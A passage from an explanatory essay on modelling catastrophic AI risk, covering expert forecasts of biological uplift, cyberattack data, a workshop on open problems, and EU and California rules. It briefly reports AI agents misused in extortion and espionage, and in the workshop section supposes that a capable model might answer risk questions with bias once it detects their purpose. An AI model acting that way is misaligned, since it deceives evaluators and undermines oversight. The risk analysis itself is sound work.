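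AI may not have caused the fivefold rise. A world in which AI models can do these things may also have cheaper equipment and more people trained to use it, and the experts could have taken this into account. If AI did cause the whole increase, and such an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, preventing the increase would be worth $12 billion a year.

The median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are, which matters a great deal for a rare disaster. If five experts answer 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent, their median is 0.3 percent, but their average is 2.3 percent, nearly all of it due to the highest answer. A government would ignore how worried that one expert is if it used the median, and mostly follow that expert's opinion if it used the average.

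The institute later checked some forecasts against the laboratory trial with 153 novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with excellent records, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. This supports including generalists in such panels, but predicting how novices will do in a laboratory is a different task from predicting whether anyone will start an epidemic.

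After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028. The range of estimates narrowed notably once they also saw one another's forecasts. The small revision seems reasonable, but the narrower range is harder to justify because the trial's main result was inconclusive, so some of the agreement may simply come from reading each other's answers.

The forecasters also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They apparently think laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an attacker. The estimate is useful because it links something researchers can measure to the likelihood they want to know, although the link is itself a judgement.

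### Checking the estimates

Analysts can check a model of common cyberattacks against the number that actually occur. If it predicts 135 successful attacks a year and a reliable count finds 40, they know within a year that something is wrong. An epidemic forecast may never be tested this way. As with nuclear terrorism, years without such an event are weak evidence. Even fifty of them would favour a yearly risk of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent by less than two to one.

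Data on cyberattacks are much worse than one would expect from the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so the chance of success is hard to calculate. Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and lock its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them.

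Analysts can at least learn from incidents what attackers already do with AI. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. Later, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Analysts can use such cases to revise an estimate for a particular stage of an attack, even if they don't know how many similar attacks went unnoticed.

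SaferAI's formula also works poorly for attacks that have never happened, because the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of amateur hackers who attack a uranium processing plant. An analyst would have to invent the number of attempts, and much the same is true for most catastrophic biological attacks.

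### What 22 experts left unresolved

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these methods. The specialists did not settle how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened and that the model is meant to help prevent. They suggested testing parts of a model against trials with volunteers and checking whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change, although conclusions that hold could still be wrong.

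They also worried about steps that succeed or fail together. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. This can badly distort the product, as it did with Mueller's hurdles to a nuclear bomb. Correcting it requires yet more estimates, because a model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related and a model with 10 inputs has 45. (SaferAI's models deal with part of the problem by making the stages depend on the same test scores.)

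Another concern was that nobody can model every scenario, so many estimates of total risk may be lower bounds. This does little harm when an official is comparing two safeguards against the same attack, but it is a serious problem for thresholds. If a company's modelled scenarios add up to an 8 percent chance of disaster, it cannot claim to be below a 10 percent limit, because the scenarios it left out might add another 5 percent. The proposal to express thresholds as probabilities therefore depends on estimates of total risk, which these models are worst at producing.

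Participants disagreed about using AI models to simulate experts. The approach is attractive because human experts who know both AI and the relevant field are scarce and expensive. But using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is somewhat circular, and a capable model might give biased answers if it detects the purpose of the questions.

There was more agreement that the field will need several different models. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. An official can then choose that safeguard without knowing which estimate is right. If the models also differ on the safeguard, comparing them may reveal which assumption causes the difference.

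### Duties in the EU and California

Governments have begun to ask for such assessments before researchers agree on how to make them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that supports the AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls on signatories with the most advanced models to both model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

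California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier model developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their risk assessments and mitigation plans. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both figures are measures of the event's severity, not its probability.

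Two companies could therefore assess equally dangerous models and publish results that nobody can compare. One might report level 6 on a banded scale, and the other an expected loss of $81 million a year from a single kind of attack. RAMCAP dealt with a similar problem at dams and refineries by giving every site the same list of attacks. A regulator could do the same for AI developers, and could also tell them what likelihood to assume when nobody can estimate it. The companies' results would then be comparable, even if the assumed likelihoods were wrong.
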